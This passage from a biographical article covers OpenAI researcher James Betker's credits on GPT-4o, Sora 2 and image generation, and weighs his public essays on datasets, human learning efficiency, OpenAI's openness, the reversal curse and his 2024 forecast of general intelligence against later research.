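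### Five lead roles on GPT-4o

The most detailed record of Betker's work at OpenAI is in the *GPT-4o System Card*, a report on the model's safety and abilities dated 8 August 2024. GPT-4o is an omni model, a single neural network that takes in any mixture of text, sound, images and video and produces text, sound and images. It answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person does.

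The credits list Betker as a lead in five areas. OpenAI does not define these areas, so the descriptions below use the terms' usual meanings.

| Area | What the work involves | Other leads |
|---|---|---|
| Audio pre-training | The first and broadest stage of training, when the model learns the patterns of speech and other sound from a large collection of recordings | Alexis Conneau |
| Audio post-training | Further training that turns the result into a useful spoken assistant with suitable limits | Alexander Kirillov, Yu Zhang |
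| Visual generation | Getting the model to produce images | Alex Nichol, Heewoo Jun, Casey Chu, Gabriel Goh |
| Data infrastructure | The software that stores and prepares training data and delivers it to the computers | Alex Paino, Rowan Zellers, Alex Nichol |
| Decoders | The networks that turn the model's output into sound or pictures | Allan Jabri, Jong Wook Kim |

Nobody else on the list is a lead in more than three areas. OpenAI also names Betker as a core contributor, as one of many people who wrote the launch announcement, and as someone who helped with the demonstrations. He had done a similar range of work alone for Tortoise, but at OpenAI he shared all of these jobs. The overall multimodal lead was Prafulla Dhariwal, whom he had thanked in the Tortoise paper.

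The report describes some of the audio post-training. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI allowed only preset voices, which it had made with actors, and the example answers used in post-training were all in an approved voice. A separate program checks the voice during a conversation and stops the model if its voice deviates from the approved one. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation. OpenAI also used post-training to teach GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices. It correctly refused in 98% of test cases, up from 83% for an early version.

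Betker had already worried about impersonation when he released Tortoise. But OpenAI does not say who designed the safeguards, and it names Saachi Jain as the lead for audio safety.

### Image and video credits in 2025

GPT-4o's image generator reached ChatGPT users in March 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) lists Goh as the project's lead, six people under "Foundational Research", and Betker among eleven under "Core Research". OpenAI wrote that the generator could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight.

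One sample picture in the announcement shows a woman writing on a whiteboard, with text specified in the prompt. She considers modelling text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer", then draws a diagram that runs from tokens to a transformer, to diffusion, to pixels. Betker had proposed the same sequence in Triforce in 2021. The diagram is part of a demonstration, so it is only a hint about how the real system works. Triforce was based largely on DALL-E, so it would be rash to credit the idea to him.

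His next credit is for a video model. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (30 September 2025) lists him among 26 people under "Research", but not in the leadership group. Sora 2 also generates dialogue and sound effects, so there was work for someone with his audio experience, but the list does not give individual tasks.

On 16 December 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT Images, which was up to four times faster and was better at editing photographs without changing the faces in them. *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese edition of OpenAI's announcement, lists Betker among 21 "Research Collaborators", separately from the core team of 14.

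Betker is listed as a lead in 2024 and a collaborator in late 2025, but this doesn't establish that his role declined. OpenAI chooses new headings for each release and does not define them, and Ramesh, a senior figure who led the company's "World Simulation" work, is also among the December collaborators. The lists don't show how much each person did, so someone who designed an essential component can appear beside someone who helped for a few weeks. They also don't show when the work took place, which matters for models that take a year or more to build. The order of names is a poor guide too, since OpenAI states that the GPT-4o contributors are in alphabetical order, but several of the groups are not.

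### His current position

In mid-2024 Betker wrote on his blog that he planned to spend most of his time in the coming years on embodied AI, meaning systems that perceive and act in the physical world. None of his known credits since then is for a robot or a model that controls one. The closest is the video-generation model Sora 2, since OpenAI presents video models as progress towards simulating the world and, eventually, towards "robotic agents".

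Seven of the other December collaborators had also been on the Sora 2 research list. This would be consistent with Betker having worked mainly with the video group in 2025, though OpenAI has not described his position that way. The company released its next image model on 21 April 2026 with *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), and it is unclear whether he contributed to it. It closed the Sora product on 26 April. Betker could have been working on robotics all along without a public credit. His last dated credit is from December 2025, and his present role is undocumented.

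## What he has argued in public about data, openness and general intelligence

Betker's early blog posts were reports on experiments, with plots, settings and failures. Since joining OpenAI he has mostly written essays. He kept up some technical writing for a while, including posts in the summer of 2023 on debugging neural networks and on ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a system to see what it contributes. But he could no longer describe the systems he was working on, and he once gave tightened secrecy in the industry as the reason. On Non_Interactive he now describes his writing as "skewing towards the philosophical" and done "off the clock". He also posts less. The blog's index lists ten posts from December 2022 to 18 October 2023, and the next ten took about two years.

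These essays are weaker evidence than the project notes. When he claimed in 2021 that super-resolution networks improve with larger batches, anyone could look at his plot, download his code and test the claim. His later claims about training rest on work inside OpenAI that outsiders cannot repeat, though they are still informed, since few people have trained as many large generative models. His forecasts are easier to judge because he put dates on them.

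### The dataset essay

In his best-known essay, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a post of little more than 200 words published on 10 June 2023, Betker wrote that he had trained many models at OpenAI and was struck by how similar the results were. He found that with the same data, enough parameters and enough training time, nearly every model "converges to the same point". Large diffusion models made the same images whether they were built from convolutions or transformers, and so did autoregressive models. He presumably meant the same kinds of images, not identical copies.

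Betker reasoned that training rewards a generative model for matching its data, including patterns that nobody set out to teach, such as which photographs people tend to take. Two networks large enough to match the same data closely must therefore resemble each other. Their design mainly affects how much computing power they need to reach that match. He went further and concluded that the dataset, and "nothing else", determines a model's behaviour. On this view, the names ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets.

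He published no experiment to support the claim. Five months later, in *Compute Multipliers* (2023), he proposed testing a new dataset by training two otherwise identical models for the same time and comparing their losses. The caption experiments for DALL-E 3 came close to this standard and showed that better data helps. But they all used the same model design, so they cannot show that design makes no difference.

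The essay reached more readers in April 2024, when a well-known programmer quoted it on his blog. The quotation left out the examples about image generators, so people who discovered the essay this way saw only the general claim, which is easy to read as being about chatbots.

Later research supports the idea that data matters a great deal. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data with and without computer code, then tested them on tasks that involve no code. Adding code improved the models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%.

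The stronger claim, that nothing else matters, has less support. In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim et al. (2026) fixed the training data at 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could become with unlimited computing power. Performance levelled off at different points depending on the training method. They estimated that averaging the predictions of several separately trained models would beat a single model of any size. They could then train one model an eighth the size of the group and keep 83% of the benefit. Their best combination of methods reached the same loss as the ordinary method with about a fifth of the data.

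This contradicts Betker's claim when data is scarce and a model has to read it many times. He was working with much larger collections, where different models may well end up more alike. Even there, models seem to miss much of what the data contains. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, researchers at Apple let a model look up passages from existing training datasets while it answered questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, this helped about as much as using five times the training compute. A model that had fully absorbed the data would have gained much less from looking it up.

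Training methods have also changed since 2023. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. It improved with more time to think and with more reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives rewards for good ones. Longer thinking needs no new data, but whether reinforcement learning does depends on what counts as a dataset, since the model produces the attempts it learns from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* counts building practice environments for such training as a way of improving data, alongside paying experts to demonstrate tasks. Defining data that broadly makes Betker's claim harder to refute but less informative to an engineer.

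Betker soon took a more moderate position. In *Learned Structures*, posted in March 2024, he wrote that a few kinds of design change do improve a network's performance at every size. Some keep the numbers stable during training. Others give the network new ways to combine information, such as attention, which lets tokens affect one another, and mixture of experts, which he had adapted for his switched convolutions.

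He suspected that these structures help because they let a network learn in stages. In his account, all the parameters compete early in training to learn the same simple patterns, such as "park" and "frisbee" often appearing near "dog". Attention and expert selection are useless until those patterns are in place. He offered no evidence for this, but the selectors in his switched convolutions had also had trouble learning from the noisy signals of a new network, so he added them late.

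This does not necessarily contradict the dataset essay, since a better design could reach the same end point sooner. But he now called learnable structures "probably the most fascinating research direction" in network design, which is surprising if only the dataset matters.

### Do children learn from less data?

Betker's *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) uses a rough calculation to dispute the common claim that children learn from far less data than language models do. Llama 65B, a language model from Meta, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per token. A three-year-old who is awake 12 hours a day has been awake for about 47.3 million seconds. The child has therefore received more raw data than Llama if each of those seconds brings more than about 474,000 bits.

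Betker thought it easily does. He put touch at 4 million bits per second and hearing at 160,000. For sight he multiplied 576 million pixels by 23 bits of colour and two eyes, which gives about 26 billion bits. He accepted that the brain attends to only a tiny part of this, but even one part in 10,000 would be enough.

The arithmetic is sound, but the quantities are not directly comparable, because much of what an eye receives in one second repeats the second before. Betker replied that text on the internet is repetitive too, and that repetition probably helps both children and models learn what matters. A harder objection is that people born deaf or blind reason as well as anyone else, though they receive far less sensory data. This suggests that the volume of sensory data does not explain how children learn so much from far fewer words than a language model needs. Betker conceded that the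 brain uses far less energy than any computer doing comparable work.

### In defence of OpenAI

When Betker told people in 2022 that he had joined OpenAI, the most common response was an eye roll. Programmers who shared their code freely resented a company with "open" in its name that kept its best models private. In *I've Joined OpenAI*, he argued that they owed OpenAI more than they admitted. Tortoise depended heavily on OpenAI's published work, and he thought the same was true of Stable Diffusion, the leading open image generator of the time. Its general approach resembled that of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model, and it used the part of CLIP that processes text. He also thought its diffusion code looked "inspired" by OpenAI's, which he said he could recognize because he had borrowed so much of it himself.

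Betker attributed OpenAI's secrecy partly to the time it takes to turn research code into something the public can use. He said researchers with plenty of ideas would rather pursue the next one, especially when the people they are helping are hostile. He suggested that readers occasionally leave a thank-you on a GitHub project.

His main argument was about safety. He expected to sound like a "corporate shill", but he believed that AI systems were dangerous and becoming more so. He criticised laboratories that published papers without code, because nobody could properly examine the ethics of their systems. He also criticised those that avoided generative models, because they had little effect on society. He considered organisations that worked in complete secrecy the worst, and asked readers to imagine that Cellebrite, which sells tools for breaking into phones, had built Tortoise and told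 nobody. He thought OpenAI might be the only company facing the problem of releasing powerful models "head-on".

Betker did not defend every decision OpenAI had made. He thought everyone could now laugh about its decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2 at first for fear of misuse, and he was not convinced that image generators needed "gender and race equity built in". He agreed that OpenAI could be more open, and said he had received strong support for his wish to release some of his own projects. OpenAI has nevertheless kept the main models he later worked on, including DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, private.

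The best reply to this defence is that companies also keep secrets to make money, as Betker's own later writing shows. *Compute Multipliers* is about discoveries that let a model of any size reach the same quality with less computing power. He calculated that a 5% improvement is worth $5 million to a company with 4,000 graphics cards at $25,000 each. It is worth more than buying 5% more cards, because larger clusters waste more time on communication. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had described such discoveries as some of his company's most valuable secrets. Betker wrote that he therefore "obviously can't share specifics".

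Betker did not discuss safety in that explanation or argue that cheaper training could also bring dangerous systems closer. His examples of OpenAI's generosity are also dated. The company had published the work he relied on by 2021, and its later DALL-E 3 paper left out most of the model's design.

OpenAI later became somewhat more open again. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison linked to a video of OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b running on a phone. According to OpenAI, the model performs about as well on common tests as o3-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

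### The web as a casualty

Betker was much gloomier about the web. In *GPT might be an information virus* (9 March 2023), he predicted how the web would change over the next two to five years. Businesses would use ChatGPT to produce advertising disguised as information, and do in less than a year what content farms had done in a decade. People would stop writing because nobody would notice their work, and stop reading because they could ask an assistant instead. Google could not detect the generated text, so its search engine would stop working reliably.

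Betker, who had spent about five years at Google, thought the company could survive but needed new products before its advertising income disappeared. He also saw a possible use for a decentralised web and cryptocurrencies, since the flood would stop only if publishing cost more than it earned.

Betker called generated text "undetectable and therefore unstoppable". A year earlier he had published a detector for Tortoise's speech, but it had to recognise only that system's output. He thought the spread of generated text would happen with or without OpenAI, and was glad that a company committed to "doing it right" was leading it.

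People still search with Google and write for the web in late 2026, so the worst of this has not happened, though his timeframe has more than a year left. In a later Hacker News discussion, *GPT might be an information virus (2023)*, one commenter accepted the metaphor but thought the real damage was that everyone's writing had become the same. Betker's more hopeful prediction in the essay, that within a few years people could carry a flawed but useful summary of human knowledge on a USB stick, has held up better. The phone running gpt-oss-20b came close in two and a half years.

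### Memory and reasoning

In *The State of ML in 2023*, posted that October, Betker discussed what machine learning had not yet achieved. He mentioned a newly discovered weakness that did not worry him, and explained why eleven days later. Researchers had shown in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on "A is B" often cannot work out that "B is A". For example, a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may fail to answer who the first woman in space was. It assigns the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers called this a failure of generalisation.

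In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), Betker saw the reversal curse as a problem of memory. He compared a model's internal state to a small set of slots that fill with facts relevant to the prompt. "Tom Cruise" appears often in the training data, so the name brings up many facts, including his mother's name. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", his mother, appears rarely and brings up almost nothing. But if the prompt states that she is Tom Cruise's mother, GPT-3.5 easily names her son. Betker concluded that models can reason about facts in the prompt even when they cannot retrieve them from memory. He added that people have similar trouble, since many can picture a face from a name but cannot recall the name from a face.

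Later experiments support part of this. Lin, Fu and colleagues found in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* that models can reverse a fact when both names appear in the question, as in a multiple-choice test. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found that models recall a fact in reverse only if their training made them predict the missing name directly. This fits Betker's account of memory, but it also supports the original researchers, because a model that had learned the relationship would not need training in both directions.

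### Three to five years to general intelligence

At first Betker wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something that might not arrive. In *go/rulesofthumb*, posted on 6 January 2024, he recalled an internal Google website that priced computing resources in software engineers. It had been a joke, but he now had to consider whether he would rather have three people working under him or 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 graphics cards. At the price he had used two months earlier, the cards would cost $25 million, far more than three employees would. He expected people who solve problems for a living to compete more and more with raw computing power, "even if we don't achieve an autonomous 'AGI'".

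In *GPT-4o* (2024), written just after the model came out, Betker explained that he had joined the project in mid-2023 with Alexis Conneau to build larger speech models. Neither had expected to get so far so quickly. He began taking walks while talking to GPT-4o and letting it watch through his phone's camera, and found its knowledge of the physical world imperfect but "surprisingly capable".

On 3 June 2024 he published his forecast, *General Intelligence (2024)*. A generally intelligent agent, as he defined it, needs three things:

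- a way to observe and act in a complex environment, usually through a body
- a world model, which gives it quick and fairly accurate expectations, like human intuition
- a way to think slowly and deliberately about any subject

Betker would call an agent generally intelligent if it could pursue a goal coherently over long periods. The agent would think of ways to reach the goal, make a plan, act and compare the result with what it expected. It would then update its world model if necessary, revise the plan and continue. It would not have to succeed, since some goals are too hard for anyone. Betker did not say how long a period was long enough, so people could disagree about whether a system qualifies.

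| Part | Betker's estimate | In calendar terms |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Probably good enough already | June 2024 |
| Reasoning | 2 to 3 years | June 2026 to June 2027 |
| Embodiment | 1 to 2 years, at the same time | June 2025 to June 2026 |
| Combining the parts | 1 to 2 years more | June 2027 to June 2029 |

He leaned towards the earliest date for something he would personally call AGI. He thought it would take a few more years to convince critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus.

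Reasoning arrived sooner than Betker predicted. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, little more than three months after his prediction. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) quotes the company's description of the model as designed "to spend more time thinking". In a talk posted that October, OpenAI researchers explained that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to break problems into steps and correct its own errors. Agents built on later models of this kind now plan a task on a computer, carry it out, check the result and try again. These steps make up most of Betker's cycle. He worked at OpenAI while it was developing o1, so he may have known more than he could write.

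Betker's prediction about embodiment is harder to judge because he described it in two ways. He expected "really impressive progress" within one to two years, but his timetable also required embodiment to be ready by then. The progress he expected did happen. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, cites 2026 projects by Anthropic and Waddle Labs in which language models control robots. But robots are still not dependable. In Sacra's interview *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia describes a field in "try everything mode", still looking for the data that would raise success rates from 80 or 95% to 99.99%. Xia's admission is more credible because he sells robots and has every reason to be optimistic.

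His confidence about world models looks premature. He thought a model could learn whatever it lacked, including the basic knowledge a cat has, by acting in the world and learning from the results, though he admitted that AI researchers had hardly tried this yet. Eighteen months later, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* described laboratories still training models in advance to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn such skills on the job.

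*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by researchers from the Center for AI Safety and many other institutions, offers a rival definition based on whether a system matches the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They tested ten abilities, none of which requires a body, and gave GPT-5 a little under 60%. It did worst at storing new long-term memories. This is similar to the weakness under Betker's definition, because his agent would need such memories to learn from its actions. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger.

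Betker forecast that AGI would arrive between June 2027 and June 2029. He ended the forecast by saying he was "really excited to see how this ages". In 2026 he titled another post "We Should Slow Down".
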